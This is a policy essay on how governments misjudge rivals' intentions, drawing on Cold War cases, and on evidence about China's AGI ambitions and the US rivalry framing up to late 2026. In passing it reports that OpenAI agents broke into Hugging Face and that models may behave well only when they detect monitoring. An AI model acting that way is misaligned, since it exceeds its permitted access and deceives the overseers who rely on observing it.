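In a 1968 article, the political scientist Robert Jervis proposed that the more ambiguous the evidence, the more people's existing theories shape how they read it. His 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, described two ways this can lead to war, which MIT OpenCourseWare course notes call the spiral model and the deterrence model. In the spiral model, a state threatens a rival that is only frightened, and the rival arms itself in response. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions to an aggressor, who takes them for weakness and demands more. Whether a state should be firm or conciliatory therefore depends on which kind of rival it faces. When a policy fails, its supporters can say it didn't go far enough, so they may learn nothing from the failure alone.

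In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo used archives to study what evidence governments use to judge a rival's intentions. She examined how Britain judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and how the Carter and second Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. In an earlier article, which drew on more than 30,000 documents, she found that leaders rely on their own theories and on vivid impressions, above all from meeting the other side's leaders, while intelligence services count weapons.

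Jimmy Carter's advisers regularly disagreed about Soviet intentions. When the Soviet Union intervened in the Horn of Africa in 1978, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, saw a grand design, while Cyrus Vance, the Secretary of State, saw opportunism. Carter sided with Vance until the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, when he decided that the Soviet Union was expansionist. He had met Leonid Brezhnev in Vienna that June and thought they had reached an understanding, and he took Brezhnev's excuse for the invasion as an insult to his intelligence. Vance still thought the Soviet motive was mainly defensive.

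Personal contact had the opposite effect on Ronald Reagan, who met Mikhail Gorbachev at four summits and came to call him a friend. Gorbachev also signaled his intentions through concessions, such as accepting deeper missile cuts than the United States and withdrawing from Afghanistan. These concessions convinced Reagan and his Secretary of State, George Shultz, that Soviet aims had changed. They did not convince Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, who had begun as the most hawkish of the three. The U.S. intelligence agencies continued to judge Soviet aims by Soviet weapons.

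Scholars disagree about this period. In a later book, Rosato cites the end of the Cold War as a case where the two powers supposedly trusted each other but kept struggling for advantage. Both accounts could be true, since a president may trust his counterpart while his defence department keeps planning against him. Gorbachev's signals, then, worked on the president, who mattered most, but only after years of effort and with some luck in who held the office.

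In the 1930s, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain and his ambassador in Berlin, Nevile Henderson, showed the danger of relying on impressions when they gave weight to Adolf Hitler's private assurances. The military chiefs counted German divisions and aircraft, but this did not allow them to predict reliably when war would start. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready before January 1942. That November, the British military attaché in Berlin correctly predicted war in the autumn of 1939.

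Yarhi-Milo chose not to test whether leaders or intelligence services were right more often, since that would require knowing what the adversaries believed. Her findings still matter for any prediction about a rival, because a president and his intelligence agencies may agree for unrelated reasons that a rival is hostile, or disagree because neither is looking at the other's evidence. Stansfield Turner, Carter's intelligence chief, recalled deferring to the president about Brezhnev because Carter had met him and Turner had not.

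### Planning against capabilities

Military planners have an old rule of preparing for what a rival is able to do, whatever it intends. The rule makes sense because a leader can change his mind much faster than a state can build a fleet. George Tenet, a later CIA director, told a conference that intelligence is "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them". The drawback is that a state pays to counter moves its rival has no plan to make, and its preparations may frighten the rival into making them.

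The rule doesn't even remove the guesswork. A weapon ordered today has to counter the forces a rival will have in five or ten years, which depend on what the rival decides to build. Yarhi-Milo found that American estimates were sometimes circular. Analysts made assumptions about Soviet intentions to forecast Soviet forces, then used the forecast to judge Soviet intentions. Raymond Garthoff, who had worked on Soviet estimates at the CIA, described the same habit in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. Nearly all the effort went into capabilities, while judgments about intentions were "more often assumed", and analysts sometimes used the worst case alongside or instead of the most likely one.

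Governments misjudge capabilities too. According to War on the Rocks, some American decision-makers underestimated Japan's military before Pearl Harbor. In 1979, reports of a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba caused panic in Washington until officials realised the brigade had been there since 1962.

### The German bomb

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, which Leo Szilard had largely drafted, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. The letter contained little evidence about Germany. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American uranium experiments.

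The guess was partly right, because the German army did start a uranium project in 1939. But by 1942 the army had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it handed the work to civilian researchers. That same year, the United States began the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion. Germany never achieved even a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team had produced in Chicago in December 1942.

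The Allies had evidence that the race was one-sided well before the bomb was built. By early 1944, British intelligence had concluded that Germany was not doing large-scale nuclear work. That November, Alsos, an American mission of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies through Europe, found the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, its scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of making one soon. The German physicists also misjudged their rival. They had generally assumed that they were ahead, and secret recordings from their internment in England captured their disbelief at the news of Hiroshima.

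Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. He left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up trying to build one, and is usually described as the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test, and in August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan.

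The original decision was not fragile. If a German bomb would have meant losing the war, a small chance of one was enough to justify the project, and in 1942 nobody could have put that chance at zero. Einstein took a harsher view of his own part, saying in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail. The case shows more clearly that disproving a prediction may not stop the policy it started. By the end of 1944 the project had acquired other purposes, along with factories, staff and momentum. Hatz reports a study by Toby Ord of how Soviet spying defeated the Manhattan Project's security, so the project also gave a different rival, the Soviet Union, a head start.

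### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies had few direct observations, so they estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would choose to build. In February 1960, a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint judgment, predicted 140 to 200 Soviet intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The Air Force expected more, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president that year on the "missile gap".

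American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in August 1960. On 21 September 1961, a new estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, and historians now generally think only about four were operational at the main base. The United States was well ahead. The Soviet Union had the industry to build a larger force, but its first missile was cumbersome, and its leaders chose to wait for a better one.

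So the analysts' error about Soviet weapons came from an error about Soviet intentions. They knew roughly what Soviet factories could produce and wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders would use much of that capacity. Khrushchev's boasts encouraged the assumption. In Rosato's terms, he was a weak leader posing as a strong one. He may have deterred an attack, but he also helped to provoke an American build-up that left the Soviet Union further behind.

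Kennedy sped up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes in early 1961, before the new count, and did not reverse course after it. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, acknowledged that the Soviet Union had very few missiles in 1961 and that Washington had no evidence of a Soviet plan to build as many as possible. He said the United States had prepared for the worst plausible case, and that with better information it would not have needed so large an arsenal. He still maintained that the decision had been justified, given what he knew, and added that it must have affected Soviet plans.

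The planner can cite the capabilities rule and say that he acted prudently. He may be right, but the country has paid for weapons it didn't need, and its rival has new weapons to match. The Soviet Union overtook the United States in the number of intercontinental missiles around the end of the 1960s. By then American analysts had gone from overestimating Soviet forces to underestimating them. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared the forecasts of the 1960s with the forces that the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that the forecasts had been too low for years.

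### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, which would reason with stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. Japanese firms had recently overtaken American ones in cars and memory chips, so the announcement caused alarm. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading American AI researcher, and Pamela McCorduck warned in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* that the United States could lose its lead in computing to Japan.

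That October the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, published its plan for the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA promised a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles, and it spent about $1 billion on the initiative over ten years. Congress also passed the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which reduced the antitrust risk for rival companies doing research together. In their 2002 history *Strategic Computing*, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman trace the initiative largely to ambitions that DARPA officials already had, though the Japanese project helped them sell it.

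In this case the Americans read their rival's intention correctly, which was easy because Japan had announced it at an international conference. They were wrong about what the project could achieve. Japanese researchers built several parallel computers designed for logical reasoning, but ordinary commercial machines improved so fast that few people wanted them, and in 1992 the ministry gave the software away. The American initiative also failed to produce the thinking machines in its plan, although it paid for useful work on parallel computing and speech recognition.

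Both governments had wrongly assumed that a large, well-organised programme could reach machine intelligence with the methods then in fashion. This was a mistake about the technology, so spying on Tokyo would not have exposed it. It was also a cheap mistake, since a billion dollars over a decade was little by the Pentagon's standards. Nobody had to accept a serious danger to pursue the programme. Some of the research was worth having anyway, and DARPA's managers could defend the programme without mentioning Japan.

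### Soviet biological weapons

Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stockpile. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972, with the Soviet Union as one of its three sponsors. It banned the development and possession of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The United States and Britain accepted this partly because the Soviet Union would not agree to inspections, and partly because they thought the weapons had little military value for a nuclear power. They were implicitly predicting that the Soviet Union would either comply or gain little by cheating.

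Instead, the Soviet Union expanded its programme and set up a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, to hide much of the work. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) describes an effort that employed tens of thousands of people and turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found the story plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of its institutes, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

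Of the four cases, this one most strongly supports distrusting a rival's promises. In Kydd's model, the Soviet signature was a first step with too little at stake to reveal much about Soviet plans, because a government that meant to cheat lost almost nothing by signing a treaty that nobody could check. The error allowed a large biological arsenal to grow for nearly twenty years, while officials who had suspected cheating lacked the evidence to prove it.

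At least some Soviet officials made the opposite mistake. They thought the American renunciation was a trick, even though Nixon had destroyed a whole class of weapons, which is about as strong a signal as a state can send. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, said that his superiors had told him the renunciation was a fraud, and that he believed them until he toured the disused American sites in December 1991. American intelligence may have contributed to this belief. Garthoff later argued that a deception operation had fed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme.

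The American renunciation of biological weapons survived all this quite well. Nixon's advisers had judged that the United States was better off without the weapons whatever the Soviet Union did, so learning that it had cheated gave Washington no reason to start making them again. The treaty depended much more on Soviet behavior, since most of its value lay in restraining other countries.

### A sample of famous failures

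Governments exaggerated the threat in three of the four cases and underestimated it in one, but this ratio can't be used to estimate how often governments exaggerate. Historians and commentators remember these episodes because somebody was badly wrong. Correct predictions get less attention, especially when a government correctly expects its rival to do nothing. Hatz's review finds that researchers use nuclear history to supply concepts and cautionary examples for AI, uses which don't require the two technologies to be very similar. These uses don't require a representative sample of cases either, but estimating an error rate does.

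A fairer test would record predictions before anyone knew the outcome. Philip Tetlock did this for political forecasts in general, collecting tens of thousands from 284 experts over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the forecasts were less accurate than simple statistical rules. Few of them were about a rival's secret plans, and the experts had no access to classified evidence, so his result is only a reason for modesty about predictions of what rivals intend.

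Governments do sometimes get a rival's intentions right when the stakes are high. In the winter of 2021–22, American and British intelligence correctly warned that Russia would invade Ukraine, while French and German officials doubted it, though they could see the same troops massing on the border. Many of the same American officials then expected Kyiv to fall within days, because they had overestimated the Russian army even though they could count its tanks and soldiers.

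## What does the evidence show about China's aims in AI?

American politicians usually assume that China is trying to reach AGI or superintelligence before the United States does. This is easier to test than claims about Soviet missiles were in 1960, because Chinese officials publish many plans and speeches about AI. But "China" covers several groups with different aims: the Communist Party's leaders, the ministries that write plans and hand out money, the companies that train models, and the army and security services. A founder's statement that he wants AGI is good evidence of his company's aims but poor evidence of Xi Jinping's.

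### What the plans ask for

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan (about $150 billion). The State Council did want China to lead the world, and Americans often cite the plan as proof of a race, but it set targets for scientific standing and industrial output and gave no date for reaching AGI.

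The AI Plus initiative, which the State Council launched in August 2025, focuses on getting AI used widely. It aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. China could plausibly meet both targets with models no more general than today's.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) gives AI far more prominence than the previous plan did. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a forum of specialists, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI, against six in the 2021 plan. He also finds striking similarities to the American AI Action Plan. Chinese planners write of "fierce international competition" and of storming heavily fortified positions. They clearly see themselves as competing with the United States, but most of their aims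 concern factories, chips, robots and public services.

The plan mentions AGI only once. According to Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology who took part in the forum, it encourages "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI". The government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for the year, doesn't mention AGI. Costigan concludes that Beijing considers AGI a worthwhile long-term subject for researchers but isn't staking the country's future on it. The leadership's interest goes back to at least April 2023, when the Politburo called for attention to general AI.

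Costigan also argues that the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, means AI with general uses, whereas American definitions of AGI stress human-like intelligence. This is a weaker point, because Chinese writers use the same term for AGI. Fan (2026), in *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* ("What Kind of AGI Do We Need?"), puts the English letters "AGI" directly after it. Fan Yaolin works at a research centre of the industry ministry and published the article in the state newspaper Guangming Daily. He thinks society needs AGI, but only a kind that people can observe, constrain and hold to account. He rejects building it first and adding guardrails later, because models may behave well only when they detect monitoring. Fan can't speak for his ministry, but his article shows that officials can want AGI without wanting it as fast as possible.

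Local officials and banks in China use government plans to decide what to fund, so a goal that gets one cautious phrase is unlikely to attract as much money as AI Plus. But leaders who had decided on a crash programme might well keep it out of public documents, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons. The plans are therefore good evidence that Beijing wants AI in wide use, but weaker evidence that it has no larger ambition.

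### Companies that want AGI, and more

Some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and their leaders have said so plainly. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr in 2024 that AGI was his company's goal. In September 2025, Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI a certainty and only a starting point, with superintelligence as the final aim.

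Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats Liang and Wu as exceptions. It argues that Chinese developers compete mostly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. Moonshot, for instance, trained a reasoning model to run on four-bit numbers, which saves memory and lets it work on cheaper hardware. Alibaba and others give their models away and charge for services built on them. ByteDance and the manufacturer ZTE have launched a phone whose assistant can operate apps by itself, and several firms are trying to mass-produce humanoid robots.

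Some of these activities reveal more about China's aims than others. Companies seeking customers would be expected to give models away and put assistants in phones. Work on efficiency is ambiguous, because a laboratory that wants AGI but can't get enough chips also has good reason to make the most of those it has.

The state encourages these companies without telling them what to build. Charles Sun of Yale, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, describes a system of subsidies and purchasing rules that makes it cheapest for companies to follow official priorities. The Finance Ministry has proposed a 20 per cent price advantage for domestic products in government tenders, and energy subsidies have reportedly halved power costs for some data centres that use Chinese chips. The system rewards companies for using Huawei's chips or selling to a ministry, but Sun mentions no comparable reward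 for being first to AGI. Liang can pursue AGI in such a system, but that doesn't show that Beijing has ordered it.

### Money and chips

China spends far less on AI than the United States, which suggests that it isn't racing to AGI in the American manner. Stanford University's AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. Those figures leave out most government money and what large companies spend from their own budgets. In mid-2025, Bank of America made a broader estimate that Chinese capital spending on AI would be 600 to 700 billion yuan that year, or at most $98 billion, with more than half of it from the government. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone spent over $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, though not all of that was for AI.

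The gap has probably not closed since. Brookings reports that the same four companies had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, a total they later raised. It also reports that American spending on AI computing may pass $2.8 trillion by 2029. In February 2025, Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year, which was one of the largest pledges by a Chinese company at the time.

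Chinese companies may be spending less because American export controls stop them from buying the best chips, rather than because China has chosen a different goal. In his 2024 interview, Liang said that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Brookings also attributes the Chinese approach partly to necessity, citing export controls and tighter budgets.

An example with invented numbers shows how much chip scarcity matters. Suppose an analyst starts by thinking it equally likely that Beijing is racing to AGI and that it isn't. If chips were freely available, a racing country might have a 10 per cent chance of spending so little, and a country with other aims an 80 per cent chance. Learning that spending is low would then reduce the probability of a race from 50 to 11 per cent. But if chips are so scarce that those chances are 70 and 90 per cent respectively,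 learning that spending is low reduces the probability only to 44 per cent.

How Beijing treats the chips it can get is a better test of its aims. When Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings. A government that thought AGI was a year or two away, and that the first country to reach it would dominate the rest, would have bought all the H200s it could. One that expected a contest of ten or twenty years might reasonably put its own factories first. The decision is therefore good evidence that China is not racing to reach AGI within a year or two, but little evidence for or against a longer race.

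China has also scattered its chips across many sites. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, describes local governments hurrying to build data centres with little regard for demand. Many state companies and agencies still run their own small installations. About 28 per cent of Chinese computing uses shared cloud services, compared with roughly 60 per cent in the United States. Scattering chips is a poor way to prepare for AGI, because companies usually train frontier models on tens of thousands of closely linked chips in one place.

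The new Five-Year Plan is meant to correct some of this waste. It calls for a national network that would pool computing power and send work to underused data centres. This is different from assembling a huge cluster for a single model, though it resembles the central pooling one would expect of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute notes that planners also want to explore "ultra-large" clusters, which would be much more useful for training. No public evidence shows that Beijing has gathered the country's chips for one AGI project.

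### What the army and security services want

The Chinese military's publicly known interest in AI is mostly about winning battles. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and Chinese strategists have since written at length about faster command, target recognition and drone swarms. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, examined 343 AI contracts that Chinese military buyers awarded in 2020. The military was buying systems for particular jobs, such as analysing intelligence, predicting equipment failures and steering underwater vehicles. The contracts are old and would not include secret purchases, but they are better evidence than speeches because the military had to pay for what it ordered.

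Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, has the same practical concerns. In an April 2026 essay summarised by Trivium China (2026), he listed the technology contest between great powers as one of six kinds of threat to China. He pointed to the use of AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, where it helped combine intelligence, recognise targets and support decisions. Armies already use such systems, so Chen could be very worried about them without thinking about AGI at all.

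Fu Xiaoqiang heads a think tank with ties to China's intelligence services. In November 2026 he wrote that the security contest was moving from equipment to algorithms, according to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026). He proposed a national network that would use AI to watch for technological, financial and biological threats in real time, and called for stronger central Party leadership. The dangers he listed included deepfakes, manipulation of public opinion and biased algorithms. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) describes a similar fear as the more immediate one for Beijing, that people will use AI to tear society apart before any rogue system does.

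If Alibaba built an AGI, China's army would very probably use it, and the Party could compel the company to hand it over. This supports the fear that China would misuse a lead in AI, but it does not show that the army is trying to obtain one. The army's known purchases suggest that it wants better weapons and intelligence tools now.

### A different race, or a different route?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, who regards the race as largely an American story, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of China racing to AGI or superintelligence. Some Chinese writers also think the two countries want different things. *China's AI Strategy*, a 2025 essay by the scholar Di Dongsheng, compares the American pursuit of superintelligence to a quest for divine enlightenment and contrasts it with China's focus on specialised systems that bring tangible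 returns. In her introduction to the essay, Rebecca Arcesati of Germany's Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that China's leaders have so far seemed to favour this pragmatic approach, although she thinks Xi Jinping's faith that AI can fix the country's problems is just as messianic.

Di wants Beijing to use subsidies, cheap loans and diplomatic pressure to persuade as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI systems before American ones take hold. He compares this to Mao Zedong's strategy of surrounding the cities from the countryside. If Beijing follows his advice, it will be in a race with the United States for customers and influence. A country can do well in that race without reaching AGI first, and it would lose less by slowing down the most dangerous research than it would in a race to AGI.

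The opposing argument is that China may be approaching AGI by a different route. William Hannas and colleagues at CSET have argued since 2023 that Chinese institutes are working towards general AI in ways that American companies neglect, including computing modelled on the brain and machines that learn by acting in the physical world. In *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), they described a state-backed plan to spread such systems across Wuhan as an alternative route to AGI. If they are right, the work on robots that Brookings counts as a separate race is part of the race to AGI.

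Both sides can therefore cite the same humanoid robot as evidence. Whether it is a product or a step towards general intelligence depends on who is building it and why, and most of its makers are manufacturers that need customers. But Hannas and colleagues show that the state funds scientists who are pursuing AGI. One example is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020 under Zhu Songchun, a computer scientist who had returned from California. In 2023 Zhu urged China's political advisory body to treat AGI like the programme that had produced the country's atomic bomb, hydrogen bomb and first satellite, which suggests that the leadership had not yet done so.

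Others concede that Beijing wasn't racing but expect it to start. In *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "once the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI" it would have a clear path to being competitive. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, staged a debate in 2025 with one side playing a believer in Beijing's AGI ambitions. Aschenbrenner's prediction is hard to refute, because every sign that Beijing cares mainly about applications can mean that it hasn't woken up yet. But the prediction has some basis, since governments do change their minds about technologies, and China's can redirect its companies quickly when it does.

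### The autumn of 2026

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, published a warning about superintelligent AI, though without using that word. Qing (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance"), wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. An intelligence explosion is the runaway self-improvement on which the dominance doctrine relies.

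Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of Chinese statements on LessWrong, quotes him and cautions that the Chinese phrase, *zhineng baofa*, can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and that some readers may take the article as the journal's own opinion rather than as a change of policy.

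The full text supports a cautious reading. The warning is a single sentence at the end of a long paragraph on deepfakes, AI attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Elsewhere Qing discusses slow international negotiations and the poor countries that AI is leaving behind, and complains about "unilateral export controls" by unnamed countries. Eleven days later the journal's website ran two shorter pieces based on the article. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) repeats the warning word for word, so the editors evidently stood by it. Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) contains the recommendations, which include red lines and permanent human control, but also room for industry to experiment. Neither piece contains a call to slow down.

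Party media and Premier Li Qiang had already raised the risk of losing control of AI. In January the People's Daily published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation about superintelligence between one of its commentators and an AI safety researcher. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026), published on *Qiushi*'s website, said that more people now regarded loss of control as a real risk rather than science fiction. Zhong blamed the incident on American neglect of safety and insisted that refusing to develop AI was never the answer. World Journal's *烏鎮峰會／李強提AI治理提倡議 反對構建「數位鐵幕」* (2026) reports that on 3 November, at an internet conference in Wuzhen, Li said that humans must stay in charge of AI and called for action to prevent loss of control. In the same speech he asked for support for new technologies and their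 large-scale use.

The *Qiushi* article is therefore the most authoritative in a series of similar warnings, but its implications for China's aims are unclear. A leadership that believes in an intelligence explosion has more reason to want to be first, since it now shares the belief on which Aschenbrenner's argument rests. It also has more reason to hold back if others do, since it thinks the process could kill everyone. So the same sentence strengthens one premise of the rivalry framing, that China is trying to reach superintelligence, and weakens another, that it would not hold back if America did. Which effect is larger depends on whether Beijing fears the technology more than being second, and nobody outside the leadership knows.

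Chinese laboratories have begun to discuss openly how AI might improve itself. In September 2026 researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a five-stage road map. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, an AI in the first stage only carries out improvements that engineers have designed, and in the second it chooses how to upgrade itself. In later stages it decides what new information or experience it needs and adapts after release. In the last stage it keeps refining the methods by which it improves. The researchers gave no timetable and asked for strict safeguards, including tests of each update before deployment.

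Zhipu, one of China's leading AI companies, said in September that about 60 per cent of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising, or nearly $3 billion, would go to its next models and to a "fully self-training system". MiniMax says that one of its models already learns from running training experiments. Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs, who has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

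This evidence shows more about ambition than about results. The road map hasn't been peer-reviewed, and in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, calls it "nonsense" that AI will start producing better and better AI by itself. The researchers acknowledge that the computing power needed could cost more than the improvements are worth. But some companies have clearly changed their aims, and two of the institutions behind the road map, Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory, depend on state support.

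Advisers to the Chinese state have left room for it to intervene in AI development. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a conference in Hong Kong that development comes first and that fear alone shouldn't hold it back. But sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, which relays reports of his speech, adds that he would restrict systems that can exceed their design limits or change their own goals. An AI in the last stages of the road map might well be such a system. Gao's rule could therefore allow nearly everything Chinese companies do now but forbid the research that matters most to an intelligence explosion, unless officials decide that the company has it under control.

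### How long an estimate lasts

Costigan's reading of the Five-Year Plan, as showing a restrained and long-term interest in AGI, was reasonable in March 2026. By late November an analyst also had to consider the road map, Zhipu's billions and the warning in *Qiushi*, but these don't make her reading wrong. The companies' stated ambition and the Party press's stated fear had changed most, while official goals stayed much the same. In May, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu, 2026), a *Qiushi* article by the head of a state research academy, had repeated Xi's view that faster AI development is a strategic question for China. Li's speech in November still emphasized applications. An analyst who treated China as one actor could easily have mistaken Zhipu's decision for Xi's.

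The evidence up to November 2026 suggests that China's leaders want AI used throughout the economy, a supply of chips that America can't cut off, and firm control by the Party. They support research on AGI, but there is no public sign that they have organised the country to reach it first. A secret programme is possible, and the leaders could also change their minds quickly, since a few people at the top can set a new priority at a single meeting.

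American policies often last longer than estimates of Beijing's aims stay accurate. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance in any half-year that those aims will change in a way that matters. The chance that they have not changed in this way after five years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. An American law or data centre can easily last that long, so if its justification depends on what Beijing wanted when it was proposed, it will probably outlast that justification.

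If China's leaders changed their aims and decided to race, they would still need chips, electricity and perhaps a year or more of construction, and foreigners would notice much of the work. Other governments would therefore have some time to respond. They would have much less if the decisive advance came from software, because a company can change how it trains an existing model without new construction.

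Several developments would be good evidence that Beijing had started to race. One is an order forcing companies to pool their best chips in a single cluster reserved for one laboratory. Another is large imports of American chips for that laboratory, despite the harm to China's own chipmakers. A deadline for AGI in the government's annual work report would also be evidence, as would military funding for training general models instead of buying particular tools. If DeepSeek and Alibaba suddenly stopped releasing their models, that would be weaker evidence, because a company may keep a model private to sell access to it.

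Other observations should lower the estimate. Binding limits on self-improving systems would show that the language in *Qiushi* had become policy, especially if officials enforced them against a favoured company such as Alibaba. The most informative event would be an end to the chip shortage, whether through Chinese production or American exports. If Chinese companies could buy all the advanced chips they wanted, and the state still steered the companies towards factories, phones and hospitals, a lack of chips could no longer explain their low spending on AGI.

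## Does the rivalry framing distort the assessment of risk?

American officials base their decisions about how much danger to accept from AI at home on their estimates of what Beijing wants. Critics say the rivalry framing biases these decisions towards taking risks. In their view, it leads officials to weigh safety only against the danger of losing, and to believe evidence of a threat more readily than evidence of restraint. Officials also get much of their information from people who gain from alarm, and they have less time for questions unrelated to China. Any of these problems could mislead a government even if China is a dangerous rival.

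### Judging safety against defeat

A regulator normally asks whether a product's benefits justify its risks. Under the rivalry framing, officials ask instead whether the product is more dangerous than losing to China, so their answer depends on how likely they think China is to win.

An inflated prediction about China can lead an official to accept too much risk from AI, even if the official makes no mistake about AI itself. Suppose an AI catastrophe would do a harm of 1 and a Chinese victory a harm of 0.5. The official believes that racing would cut the chance of a Chinese victory from 40 per cent to 10. Racing then reduces expected harm by 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, so it is worthwhile if it adds less than 15 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. But if the chance of a Chinese victory was really 10 per cent, and racing would cut it to 5, racing reduces expected harm by only 0.025, and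 the official should accept at most 2.5 points of extra risk. The inflated prediction has raised the tolerated risk sixfold.

Errors about how likely defeat is and how bad it would be multiply. If the harm from a Chinese victory would actually be only 0.1, the limit drops to 0.5 points, and an official who accepts 15 points is taking thirty times the justified risk.

It is reasonable to make this comparison, because someone who thinks defeat would be terrible should accept some danger to avoid it. But complacency can also lead the official to the wrong choice. Suppose racing adds 10 percentage points of catastrophe risk and would cut the chance of defeat from 40 per cent to 10. If the official thinks it would only cut that chance from 10 per cent to 5, he will refuse to race, even though racing would have been the better choice.

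The rivalry framing distorts the assessment of risk when people ignore the limit on how much risk racing can justify. In the example, even an official who thought racing would reduce a 40 per cent chance of defeat to zero should accept no more than 20 points of extra risk of catastrophe. Arbel and Tokson object that the race framing turns the modest benefits of an American lead into "categorical imperatives", and so cuts short the weighing of costs and benefits that other technologies receive. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting attitude the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could achieve. Given the harms in the example, that can't be true of every rule, because a rule that lowers the chance of catastrophe by one point is worth having unless it raises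 the chance of a Chinese victory by more than two.

How much risk a rule adds depends on how far it slows American companies and how much the delay matters. Abiri argues that giving up regulation makes sense only if a technological lead lasts, rules slow innovation substantially, and going faster makes the country safer on balance. He rejects all three assumptions. He argues that a lead doesn't last, citing the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. He also argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can encourage innovation.

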